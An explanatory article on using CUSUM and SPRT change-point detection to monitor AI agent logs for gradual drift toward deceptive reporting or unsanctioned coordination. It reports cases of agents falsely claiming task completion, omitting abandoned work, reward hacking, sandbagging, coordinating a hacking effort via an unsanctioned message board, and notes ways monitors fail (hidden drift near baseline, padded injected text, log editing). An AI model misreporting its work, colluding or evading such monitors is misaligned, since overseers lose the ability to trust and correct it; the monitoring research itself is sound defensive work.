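# Sequential change-point detection for gradual drift toward coordinated or deceptive agent behaviour

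## The monitoring problem and the terms it needs

Sequential change-point detection is the branch of statistics for detecting a change in the source of the data while the data are still coming in. The change happens at an unknown time, and after each observation a rule either raises an alarm or waits for the next observation. Engineers use such rules to monitor production lines, power networks and internet traffic. More recently, researchers have applied them to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps, calling tools, reading files and writing messages.

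Gradual drift is a change in behaviour that grows over many steps instead of arriving all at once. An agent may misreport its work a little more often each week, or a group of agents may start passing each other unauthorised messages, without any single step looking odd enough to stop. Checking each step by itself therefore does little to catch drift. Adding up weak evidence across steps can catch more, but this takes time and will produce some false alarms.

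### An agent's log as a stream

An agent's log records the text the model produced at each step, the tool it called, what the tool returned and how long everything took. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) turns each step into a list of 43 to 60 numbers, which cover the type of action, the delay, any error and how uncertain the model was about its own words. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the general method, which is to record each completed interaction as a prompt, a response and any feedback that followed, then reduce that record to a single score. The sequence of scores is the stream. A score can be as simple as a count of failed tool calls. It can also be a suspicion score, which measures how much a step or session looks like misbehaviour and often comes from a second model that acts as a monitor.

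Xie argues that monitoring a deployed system this way replaces the question "Is this answer good?" with "Has the system's behavior changed?" This reduces the system's behaviour to a score, and no later calculation can recover what the score leaves out. In one of Dubey's runs, the agent invented a figure while doing otherwise ordinary work, and the accumulated statistic stayed flat because the measured behaviour had not changed.

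### A ten-step example

Suppose a monitoring model gives each of an agent's steps a suspicion score from 0 to 10. Over months of ordinary work, the scores have followed a bell-shaped normal distribution with an average of 2 and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1. The operator sets a per-step alarm at 5, three standard deviations above the average. After step 4, the agent's behaviour changes slightly, and its average score rises to 3 and stays there.

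| Step | Score | Score minus 2.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.9 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 2.8 | +0.3 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 3.6 | +1.1 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 2.9 | +0.4 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 3.4 | +0.9 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 3.0 | +0.5 | 3.9 |

The highest score is 3.6, so the per-step alarm never goes off. It probably wouldn't go off for some time, because even with the average at 3, a score exceeds the threshold of 5 only about once in 44 steps. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 would flag step 7, but about one in 15 ordinary steps would also set off the alarm.

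The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a running total of the same scores, after subtracting from each the usual average of 2 and a further 0.5, called the allowance. The total resets to zero whenever it turns negative. While the agent behaves normally, each step subtracts 0.5 on average, so the total keeps falling back to zero. After the shift, each step adds 0.5 on average, and with a threshold of 3, the alarm comes at step 9.

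Dubey gives the same reason for using a CUSUM on agents: slow drift leaves each step predictable from the steps just before it, so a statistic with a short memory never crosses its threshold, while a CUSUM adds up small shifts that persist. The toy shift is easier to detect than real gradual drift because it arrives at full size, whereas the early steps of a gradual change add almost nothing to the sum.

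### The terms

The change-point is the moment after which the stream follows a different distribution. In the toy series, it falls between steps 4 and 5. The operator does not know where it is, or whether there is one.

The baseline is the description of normal behaviour against which the operator compares the stream. Here it is a bell curve with average 2 and standard deviation 1. A baseline is specific to one agent in one setting. Dubey calibrated a monitor on healthy runs of one open model, Qwen 2.5, and applied it to another, Llama 3.1, with matching tasks and tools. The monitor raised alarms on 75% of Llama's healthy runs and ranked failed runs above healthy ones barely more often than chance. After Dubey recalibrated it on Llama's healthy runs, it ranked a failed run above a healthy one about 88% of the time.

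A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed, as would have happened if the toy sum had passed 3 during the first four steps. The average run length (ARL) is the expected number of observations before a false alarm on an unchanged stream. With one score per hour, an ARL of 1,000 means a false alarm roughly every six weeks; with one per minute, roughly every 17 hours. Because the ARL is an average, a false alarm can come much sooner. A CUSUM with an ARL of 1,000 still has about one chance in ten of a false alarm within its first hundred observations.

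Detection delay is the number of observations between the change and the alarm. In the toy series it is five, steps 5 to 9.

The log-likelihood ratio measures the evidence in one observation. It is the logarithm of the observation's probability under drift divided by its probability under normal behaviour. In the example, a score of 3.6 is about three times as probable if the average is 3 as it is if the average is 2, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 1.1. A score of 1.4 is about a third as probable, which gives −1.1. Both numbers are already in the table, because the log-likelihood ratio for these two bell curves is exactly the score minus 2.5. The running sum therefore adds up the evidence from each observation, provided that the observations are independent.

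The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation once the drift has begun, which is 0.5 in the example. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) explains that a detector can respond sooner when the divergence is larger. For long ARLs, the shortest achievable delay is inversely proportional to it. If the shift were half as large, with the agent's average score rising to 2.5 instead of 3, the divergence would be 0.125. Each observation would then provide a quarter as much evidence on average, so even a detector tuned to the smaller shift would need roughly four times as long.

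### Fewer false alarms, later detection

The operator chooses the threshold. A higher threshold makes chance alone less likely to trigger an alarm, but it also delays the detection of a real change. The running-sum figures below come from a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed scores like those in the example. The last row is calculated directly from the normal distribution.

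| Alarm rule | Average steps to a false alarm (ARL) | Average steps to detect the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum above 3 | about 120 | about 6 |
| Running sum above 4 | about 340 | about 8 |
| Running sum above 5 | about 940 | about 10 |
| Single score above 5 | about 740 | about 44 |

Raising the threshold by one point adds about two steps of delay and nearly triples the time between false alarms. (The toy series uses a threshold of 3, which is low for real use, to keep the alarm within ten steps.) This trade-off holds for a given detector on a given stream. A different detector can reduce both delay and false alarms, as the bottom two rows show. The running sum with a threshold of 5 raises fewer false alarms than the single-score rule and still finds the shift four times as fast. A score that separates drift from normal work more sharply would also improve both. The threshold an operator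 should choose depends mostly on the alert budget, which is the number of alarms reviewers can investigate properly.

### Where the methods come from

The single-score rule is older. Walter Shewhart introduced control charts for manufacturing in the 1920s, with an alarm for any point outside fixed limits. Accumulating evidence came out of wartime weapons testing. According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, the US Navy asked the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University whether inspectors could legitimately stop a test early when results were very good or very bad, and by what rule. W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman passed the problem to Abraham Wald. Wallis recalled, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), that Wald first guessed such tests would be weaker than existing ones, then phoned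 the next day to say they were stronger. Wald's *Sequential tests of statistical hypotheses* (1945) set out the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which adds up log-likelihood ratios until the total crosses one of two boundaries. The SPRT is for questions whose answer doesn't change during the test. A production line can run well for months and then go wrong, and E. S. Page published the CUSUM in 1954 to detect that kind of change. Lorden's *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (1971) then gave the task its modern form, as the optimal stopping problem of finding the rule with the shortest worst-case delay among all rules whose ARL is at least some chosen figure.

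Researchers began applying change detection to language-model streams only in the last year or so, and the early results are mixed. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, adapted Shewhart's charts to groups of interacting agents. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats the point within a single answer where the model begins to make things up as the change-point. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that the classical procedures often need a baseline distribution that is known or has a simple form, which is impractical for free text. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) provides some evidence for this objection. Its CUSUM rule, developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to two other models, caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on one and 1 of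 18 on the other.

### Deception and coordination as things in a log

Monitoring needs a definition of deception that someone can check against the record. The workable definition is a report that contradicts the agent's actions. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, make this precise with two yes-or-no judgements. The first is whether the recorded actions support the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required. The second is whether the final report claims, or strongly implies, that it did. An episode is unfaithful when the first answer is no and the second is yes. An agent that fails and admits it is faithful, and so is one that falls back on a substitute source and discloses it.

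*DecepEval* (2026) describes an agent that reports a successful download after its tool returned a file-not-found message. *AgentDecept* (2026) documents less clear-cut cases. In a task to clean up a Gmail account, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted nothing and reported that all the eligible threads were gone. In a Spotify task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the additions the user wanted but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It marked the task complete and listed only the additions. A reviewer has to compare the request, the notice and the report to catch that omission.

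These mismatches also occur outside the laboratory. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding-agent sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up about 23% of the misalignment episodes. Because this figure is a share of the episodes found, it does not give the rate per session that a baseline would need.

"Coordinated" here means that agents act jointly, openly or covertly, in ways their operators did not sanction. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns a clear example, in which OpenAI agents ran a joint hacking effort through an unsanctioned message board. Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents that posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

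Collusion is narrower than unsanctioned coordination. One definition that *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reviews requires agents to benefit jointly at a victim's expense, whereas unsanctioned coordination needs no victim. Collusion also need not succeed, and *Colosseum* (2026) describes collusion "on paper", where agents attempt to collude but their measured behaviour shows almost no effect, perhaps because they coordinate badly or a safeguard blocks them. In such a case, a stream of task outcomes would probably show no change, but a stream built from the agents' messages might.

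### Change is not intent

Neither working definition includes what the agent was trying to do. A detector compares recent scores with a baseline, and an alarm justifies only the conclusion that the scores probably no longer follow that baseline. The cause could be an agent that has begun to mislead its users, but it could also be a tool that fails more often, a harder batch of tasks or an update to the monitoring model. Raising the threshold makes it more certain that an alarm reflects a real change, but does not help identify the cause.

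Researchers disagree about how much intent belongs in the definition of deception. Xu and colleagues treat an unfaithful report as a mismatch between report and record, and decline to read it as evidence of intentional deception. *DecepEval* includes purpose in its definition, requiring that the agent misrepresent the situation in pursuit of its objectives. It is much easier to determine from the log whether a statement was false than what purpose it served. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They argue that applying this label requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, that such claims are difficult to make at best, and that for current models the question of what those beliefs and goals are may have no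 settled answer.

Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may be modelling its owner's beliefs, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. Watching it whine more will not show which explanation is right, but seeing what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical might. The equivalent test for a model is to change its prompt and compare its behaviour across closely related situations. This test is run after the alarm and is not part of the detector.

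*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) draws a warning for research on AI scheming from the ape-language studies of the 1970s. Several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language, until Herbert Terrace recorded every session with the chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. The paper calls for scheming research to test mundane explanations too, with explicit null hypotheses and control conditions. In change-point detection, the null hypothesis is that the stream still follows its baseline. Rejecting it does not identify the cause of the change, which may be mundane.

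For much of the practical work, it matters less whether a model intends to deceive, since a false completion report needs correcting whatever its cause. Similarly, Smith and colleagues note that developers can measure flattery and train against it without settling whether it is deliberate deception. They worry more about a model that understands its situation and works against the measurement. Such a model could deliberately keep its scores close to the baseline, leaving very little evidence in the stream to accumulate.

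## Choosing what to score in an agent's logs

Before running any test, an operator has to decide which number to compute from the log and how often. These choices may matter more than the choice of test. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, a learned detector found the start of a made-up passage sooner than a simple linear one. Most of the gain came from a better score for each token (a word or word fragment), and only about a quarter came from adding up evidence over time. Adding up evidence should help more when a change is gradual.

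Four kinds of score are in common use.

| Score | What it measures | Cost | Ordinary causes of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of actions | How often the agent calls a tool, writes to a shared place or meets a refusal | Almost nothing | Heavier workload, new tools, legitimate retries |
| Surprise | How improbable each action is under a model of normal behaviour | Under a millisecond per step with a small predictor, more with a language model | Rare but legitimate tasks, longer conversations |
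| Embeddings | How far the content of the agent's text has moved from its usual position | One pass through a small text encoder | New topics, a new model version |
| Suspicion score | How much a step or session looks like misbehaviour to a second model | At least one model call per step or session | Honest failure, unusual but permitted actions |

### Counts of actions

Counting needs no model, and a reviewer can check the result by hand. It suits misbehaviour that consists of a particular action. If agents coordinate through an unsanctioned message board, for instance, their posts show up in a count of writes to shared locations.

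A count doesn't show why the agent acted. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) reports that a record of tool names alone cannot separate reasonable repetition from an unproductive loop. An agent that reruns a test after each fix produces the same count as one that reruns it without fixing anything, hoping it will pass.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested how well tool counts reveal a hijacked agent, meaning one that follows instructions an attacker has planted in, say, an email it reads. A detector that used only tool counts reached an AUROC of 0.78 on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent sessions. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad session scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding ten features, such as session length and the share of write-like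 calls, raised the AUROC to 0.88. But when the researchers hid the tool names, as if every tool were new, the combined detector's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. A count-based baseline is therefore likely to fail when an operator gives an agent new tools.

### Surprise at each action

The surprise of an action is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. *CENTRY* (2026) gives the example of a system that answers questions about drug interactions. The baseline predicts a cautious answer with probability 0.96 and a confident, uncited one with probability 0.04. A confident answer has a surprise of −ln(0.04), or 3.22, which exceeds the example's threshold of 2.5, while a cautious one has a surprise of 0.04. Under the baseline, one answer in 25 is confident, so a single surprising answer is weak evidence of change.

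The probabilities can come from the agent's own model, which assigns one to every token it writes, but these make a poor score. Averaged over a whole step, they mostly reflect function words and formatting, as *TRACER* (2026) points out. A model stuck in a loop also assigns high probability to its own repetition, so its surprise is low when its behaviour has broken down. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore adds a direct measure of repeated text. The alternative is a separate predictor trained on healthy runs, which Dubey used for the CUSUM monitor described earlier. Removing token probabilities from that monitor left its AUROC unchanged.

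How surprising a tool's reply looks depends on the context used to score it. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) scores each reply twice, against the tool's specification alone and against the whole conversation. A wrong but well-formed reply can look normal given the specification and improbable only given the user's messages and earlier tool replies. A failed call may look odd given the specification alone. The model's uncertainty also drifts as a conversation lengthens, so the study compares every value with the same step in a clean run of the same task. Without such a comparison, an agent that has only been given longer tasks could appear to be drifting.

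### Embeddings of outputs

An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) embed the reasoning an agent writes before it acts. For a high-risk agent, they compare the average embedding of the latest 100 examples with a reference, the average of 500 approved examples. The score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages, so it is 0 when they point the same way.

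Tracking embeddings of an agent's written reasoning can reveal changes that counts of outcomes miss. In one example, an agent keeps approving 73% of credit applications but starts approving them for different reasons. However, the written reasoning may not be the real cause of the decision, so a stable embedding does not rule out a change.

The evidence for this score is still limited. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested it on artificial vectors for 17 simulated agents, and it flagged all seven drifting agents and none of the other ten. The drift was large and sudden, so the result is little evidence of how well the score detects gradual change. The simulation also shows that the threshold is easy to miscalibrate. If the operator sets it by comparing two halves of the 500 examples, about 90% of normal high-risk agents exceed it, because an average of 100 recent examples is noisier than an average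 of 250. Setting the threshold with samples of the same sizes as in live use avoids this problem. The operator also has to build a new reference point for each new version of the agent's model, because the old one no longer works.

Detectors trained on embeddings can learn the style of a dataset instead of the behaviour. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector on AgentDrift that had an AUROC of 0.998 on that benchmark but 0.48, no better than guessing, on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo.

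### Suspicion scores and how good they are

AI companies, outside evaluators and governments already use AI models as monitors, according to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). A monitor that reads the whole transcript can compare the agent's report with its actions, so its suspicion score is the most direct of the four for detecting deception.

The main public test set is MALT, released in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. Some show reward hacking, in which the agent exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task as intended. Others show sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. With the threshold set to flag 5% of benign runs, they caught 80% to 90% of the bad ones.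 Access to the agent's reasoning helped monitors a great deal in detecting sandbagging but hardly at all in detecting reward hacking, probably because a hack has to appear in the agent's code or commands, while sandbagging may not.

These figures probably overstate how well the monitors perform. MALT has only 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking. Most of its sandbagging runs come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet following instructions to underperform, and METR then edited the reasoning to remove mentions of those instructions. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that some sandbagging may leave no trace in a transcript.

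Newer results have about the same best overall figure but show more of the variation behind it. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 examples from six datasets and reported a best AUROC of 0.962. On the two datasets of multi-step tool use, MALT and TRACE, the four strongest models with complete results scored between 0.79 and 0.90. The study left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens. False-positive rates at the same threshold ranged from 2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 35% for GPT-5 Nano. Removing the agent's reasoning from the input improved one monitor and worsened another, so an operator who changes the input format partway through can create a change-point in the stream.

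AUROC alone is a poor guide to how fast a detector will be. Abbasi and colleagues tested one monitoring prompt, AlignmentCheck, on the AgentDojo runs with two different models and got almost identical AUROCs of 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Under the prompt's own decision rule, both versions flagged about 90% of hijacked sessions, but the Llama version also flagged 17% of harmless ones, compared with only 4% for the Claude version. If hijacks rose from none to 2% of sessions, the share of sessions flagged would rise from 17.3% to 18.8% with Llama and from 3.8% to 5.5% with Claude. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which determines the shortest achievable delay, is about five times larger with Claude, so a detector using the Claude version's flags would need roughly a fifth as many sessions.

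*How does information access affect LLM monitors* reports that spending more on a monitor soon yields steeply diminishing gains in performance, and that several of the best-value set-ups showed the monitor a filtered transcript.

### Do monitors mistake honest failure for cheating?

Honest failures are far more common than hacks. If a monitor confuses the two, its scores will rise whenever the work gets harder. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a test for this confusion in which an agent matches a list of orders to delivery records. The agent saw a score equal to the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by dropping unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without doing the work. An honest agent could reach the same inflated score by recording wrong quantities and believing it had finished.

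Kezendirane replayed every episode to see whether the agent had used either loophole, then undid the suspect action and recomputed the score to check whether the action had affected it. The first study used 60 episodes from a small agent, Llama 3.1 8B, which had no instruction to cheat. They included 14 attempts to exploit a loophole, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes. The monitors received the full log and a list of the changes each action had made.

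| Monitor and its definition of manipulation | Exploits caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, two named actions | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, any action that inflates the score | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two named actions | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, any action that inflates the score | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules, no model | 14 | 1 |

With a rewritten prompt, the small monitor missed fewer exploits but raised more false alarms. Gemini was better at distinguishing exploits from non-exploits, but its 3% false-alarm rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1% to 15%. In a later study, Gemini flagged 7 of 25 scripted honest failures when it had the full log and the broader definition.

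Another study, with 300 episodes from a weaker agent, had many more honest successes. With the narrower definition, the small monitor flagged 48% of honest failures and 35% of honest successes, so most of its false alarms had little to do with failure. A steady rate of false flags is tolerable when monitoring a stream because it becomes part of the baseline. The gap between 48% and 35% is a bigger problem, because if harder tasks raised the share of failures from 20% to 60%, the flag rate would rise from about 37% to 42% without any cheating.

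The fixed rules did best on known loopholes but caught nothing when the loophole was new. In 25 scripted episodes, the agent added easy, unrequested orders to its list to raise the completed share. Gemini flagged none of them, although most of its explanations described the extra orders correctly. The small monitor flagged all 25 and, when it had only the log, none of 25 honest lookalikes. Its explanations were wrong every time, describing removals or unsupported completions that had not happened. A change detector could still use such a score, because it needs only a number that changes when behaviour does, but a reviewer should not trust the accompanying explanation. It makes sense to count known exploits with rules and keep a suspicion score as a separate stream.

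### Standardising a day of tool calls

Scores come in different units, and their normal level can depend on the time of day or the stage of a task. The operator standardises a score by subtracting the baseline average and dividing by the baseline standard deviation, which gives it mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over ordinary operation.

Suppose an agent works from 9:00 to 17:00. Over the past month of ordinary days, it averaged 30 tool calls an hour before 13:00, with a standard deviation of 6, and 50 an hour afterwards, with a standard deviation of 10. Today's log looks like this.

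| Hour starting | Tool calls | Usual average | Usual standard deviation | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 33 | 30 | 6 | +0.5 |
| 10:00 | 27 | 30 | 6 | −0.5 |
| 11:00 | 39 | 30 | 6 | +1.5 |
| 12:00 | 36 | 30 | 6 | +1.0 |
| 13:00 | 55 | 50 | 10 | +0.5 |
| 14:00 | 60 | 50 | 10 | +1.0 |
| 15:00 | 52 | 50 | 10 | +0.2 |
| 16:00 | 68 | 50 | 10 | +1.8 |

The 39 calls at 11:00 are more unusual than the 52 at 15:00, and no hour is two or more standard deviations above average. The eight scores add up to 6.0. If the hours are independent, the sum has a standard deviation of √8, or about 2.8, on ordinary days. Dividing 6.0 by 2.8 gives a standardised score of 2.1 for the whole day. About one ordinary day in 60 would score at least that high.

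The averages and standard deviations have to come from earlier, ordinary days. If the operator used today's average, the scores would always add up to zero, which would hide any steady shift.

Standardising rescales scores but does not make them follow a bell curve. Quan and colleagues' stronger monitors scored most benign transcripts near 0 and most hacks near 100. If ordinary scores have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, a single score of 50 is 16 standard deviations above the average. *SafeDream* (2026), which looks for attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, converts each risk score r between 0 and 1 into log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), then subtracts the average for benign conversations. Before the subtraction, a risk of 0.5 becomes 0 and a risk of 0.99 becomes 4.6. The method caps the log-odds at about 13.8, but one near-certain score can still outweigh many weak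 ones.

Ranking scores against reference scores works whatever the shape of their distribution. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares each score with reference scores from the same position in a text and records the share that are at least as high. This method needs many reference scores. The formula counts the new score too, so with 99 reference scores the share can't be lower than 1 in 100, however extreme the new score is.

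### Step, session or hour

Scoring every step allows the earliest alarm, but a single step gives a monitor little context. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that research agents are not yet good enough at locating hacks within a run. Scoring a whole session lets a monitor compare the final report with the work behind it, but only after the session ends. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* reviews actions asynchronously and can stop a conversation, but its documentation warns that an action may finish before monitoring identifies a concern.

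If one flagged step flags the whole session, as in AlignmentCheck, longer sessions are more likely to be flagged. If each harmless step had an independent 1% chance of a flag, about 10% of ten-step sessions and 63% of hundred-step sessions would be flagged. Comparing sessions with others of similar length removes most of this effect. Hourly totals suit counts on a busy service. On a quiet service, an hour with three sessions is much noisier than an hour with three hundred, and the standard deviation has to allow for that.

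The unit also affects how strongly neighbouring scores are correlated. Each step takes the previous ones as input, works on the same task and often retries the same failed call. Ten suspicious steps in one session may therefore be one piece of evidence counted ten times. In the example above, suppose the correlation between one hour and the next is 0.5 and halves with each further hour. The standard deviation of the day's sum then rises from 2.8 to 4.5, and the day's score drops from 2.1 to 1.3. About one ordinary day in 11 would score that high, compared with the one in 60 calculated for independent hours.

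Scoring longer units usually weakens the correlation between successive scores, and scoring overlapping windows strengthens it. Xie suggests testing for a change in the distribution of each score given the scores before it. One way is to predict each score from recent scores and monitor the prediction error. The predictor has to stay fixed during monitoring and should not rely too heavily on the last few scores, or its predictions will follow a slow drift and leave almost no error to accumulate.

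### Records the agent cannot write to

An agent that can edit its own transcript can remove evidence before any monitor reads it. In Kezendirane's sandbox, the agent acted only through a simulator, and the host wrote every action and result to a log outside the agent's control. The monitor received the agent's own text, marked as untrusted. Even a true final report is a poor substitute for such a log, because an agent that had removed three of six orders from its list could truthfully report that everything on the list was complete.

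Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend that financial institutions keep an append-only log that reveals tampering and that the risk team can read without going through the business that runs the agent. A provider's alerts cannot replace this log. OpenAI, for example, states that its alerts are not a complete audit history, and its monitoring does not cover requests made through the Chat Completions interface.

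Even a protected log contains text that outsiders wrote, such as the emails and web pages an agent reads. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the attacker's text in each hijacked AgentDrift session, and the share of hijacks caught by their combined detector fell from 77% to 3%. The detector had learned to associate short tool outputs with hijacked sessions. They tested only the effect on the scores, so a padded attack might fail for other reasons. Still, a score based on the agent's actions is harder for an outsider to manipulate than one based on the length of the text the agent reads.

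## Adding up evidence: the sequential probability ratio test and CUSUM

An SPRT suits an investigation with a definite end, because it stops and returns a verdict of "normal" when the evidence favours normal behaviour. Continuous monitoring calls for a CUSUM, which resets to zero in that case and keeps running.

### The sequential probability ratio test

Suppose a monitor flags 2% of an agent's sessions in ordinary operation. After a user complains about the agent, the operator wants to know whether the rate is still 2% or has risen to 6%. A flag is three times as likely at the higher rate, so each flagged session adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the sum. A clean session is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln(0.94/0.98), or −0.042. About 26 clean sessions cancel one flag.

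The operator also chooses two error rates: α, the chance of a drift verdict when behaviour is normal (here 0.01), and β, the chance of a normal verdict when the agent has drifted (here 0.1).

Wald derived the boundaries from these two numbers. Suppose the test returns a drift verdict once the data are at least A times as probable under drift as under normal behaviour. Every sequence of sessions that ends in this verdict is then at least A times as probable under drift. Adding up all such sequences, the drift verdict itself must be at least A times as probable under drift. Its probability is 1 − β under drift and α under normal behaviour, so A can be at most (1 − β)/α. The same argument for the normal verdict gives a lower limit of β/(1 − α). Wald placed the boundaries at these limits. On the logarithmic scale they are:

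- upper boundary: ln((1 − β)/α) = ln 90 = 4.50
- lower boundary: ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln 0.101 = −2.29

The error rates would be exact if the sum always landed on a boundary. In practice, a flag usually carries the sum past the upper boundary, so the chance of a false drift verdict in this example is about 0.7%, slightly lower than the 1% the test was designed for.

The test ends quickly when the evidence is clear. Five flags in the first 28 sessions are enough for a drift verdict, and 56 clean sessions in a row are enough for a normal one. The average length can be estimated from Wald's result that the average sum at the end of the test equals the average increment multiplied by the average number of observations. Under drift, the increment averages 0.06 × 1.10 − 0.94 × 0.042, or about 0.0267. The sum ends near 4.50 nine times in ten and near −2.29 otherwise, for an average of 3.82. Dividing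 3.82 by 0.0267 gives about 143 sessions, or closer to 155 after allowing for the overshoot. If behaviour is normal, the same approximation gives 118 sessions. A test with the same error rates and a number of sessions fixed in advance would need about 280.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the SPRT, whichever hypothesis is true. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses this property to save money when testing whether a new version of an agent has got worse. A fixed-size test needs about 109 trials to tell a 90% pass rate from an 80% one, with α at 0.05 and β at 0.1. *AgentAssay* puts the SPRT's average at 52 trials for a healthy agent and 34 for one that has regressed. The figure of 34 looks too optimistic, since Wald's approximation gives about 54 in both cases, but that is still about half as many trials as the fixed-size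 test needs.

The SPRT suits a limited investigation of one agent, where the operator can specify two rates to test and expects the true rate to stay constant until the test ends. If the true rate is 4%, which is between those two, the test takes more than 200 sessions on average, and slightly less than half of runs end in a drift verdict.

The normal rate also has to be accurate. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) considers an SPRT for deciding whether an agent's stored answer is reliable enough to replace fresh reasoning. The test compares the stored answer with the accuracy of fresh reasoning, which has to be estimated. In one calculation, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% had an actual error rate of 34% when that estimate came from 20 runs, and 8% when it came from 1,000.

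### Why an SPRT fails as a permanent watch

An SPRT on a healthy agent stops after about 118 sessions, so it would miss a change at session 500. Removing the lower boundary keeps the test running, but the alarm is then slower to respond the longer the agent has behaved well. While the agent behaves normally, the sum falls by about 0.019 per session, so after 1,000 sessions it is near −19. If the flag rate then rises to 6%, the sum takes about 700 sessions to climb back to zero and another 170 to reach the alarm threshold of 4.50.

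Zhou and colleagues found this fault in software that agents already use. Some memory systems keep a running count of each stored item's successes and failures and drop the item when failures catch up with successes. In their example, a change in the facts raises an item's failure rate from 5% to 25%. Successes still outnumber failures, so the system may never drop the item. The item has at least a 50% chance of staying in use forever under one common rule and at least an 89% chance under another.

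If the SPRT restarts after every normal verdict, the sum can never be lower than −2.29 when a change arrives, which adds at most about 86 sessions to the detection delay. Page's CUSUM removes this extra delay by raising the lower boundary to zero.

### From repeated tests to CUSUM

Each time a CUSUM of log-likelihood ratios returns to zero, it in effect ends one SPRT with a verdict of normal behaviour and starts another at the next observation.

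The same rule follows from the change-point being unknown. For every possible change-point, the operator could add up the log-likelihood ratios since that moment and take the largest total as the evidence that a change has happened. Each new observation adds the same amount to all the existing totals, so the largest one stays the largest unless starting afresh would give a higher total. The operator therefore needs to store only the largest total, and the computation per update does not grow with the length of the log.

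With a CUSUM threshold of 4.50, the operator detects a rise in the share of flagged sessions from 2% to 6% after about 147 sessions and gets a false alarm about once in 6,700 sessions. The delay is close to the SPRT's, but CUSUM keeps monitoring indefinitely.

For standardised scores that follow a normal distribution, the ratio has a simple form. If drift raises the average by δ standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio of a score z is δ(z − δ/2). Dividing by δ changes only the units, which gives the usual formula:

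S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t reaches the threshold h.

The allowance k is half the shift the operator wants to detect. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), gives k = 0.5 as a common default, which targets a shift of one standard deviation.

The last reset before an alarm also gives an estimate of when the change began. In the ten-step example at the start, the sum was last zero at step 4, so the estimate is step 5, which is correct. A reviewer can use the estimate to decide where to start reading the log.

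### How long until an alarm

David Siegmund's 1985 book *Sequential Analysis* gives a short approximation for both the ARL and the delay. Let d be the average amount by which z − k moves the sum at each step, and let b be h + 1.166. The added constant allows for the sum jumping past the threshold. The average number of steps to an alarm is then

(e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) / (2d²), or b² when d is zero.

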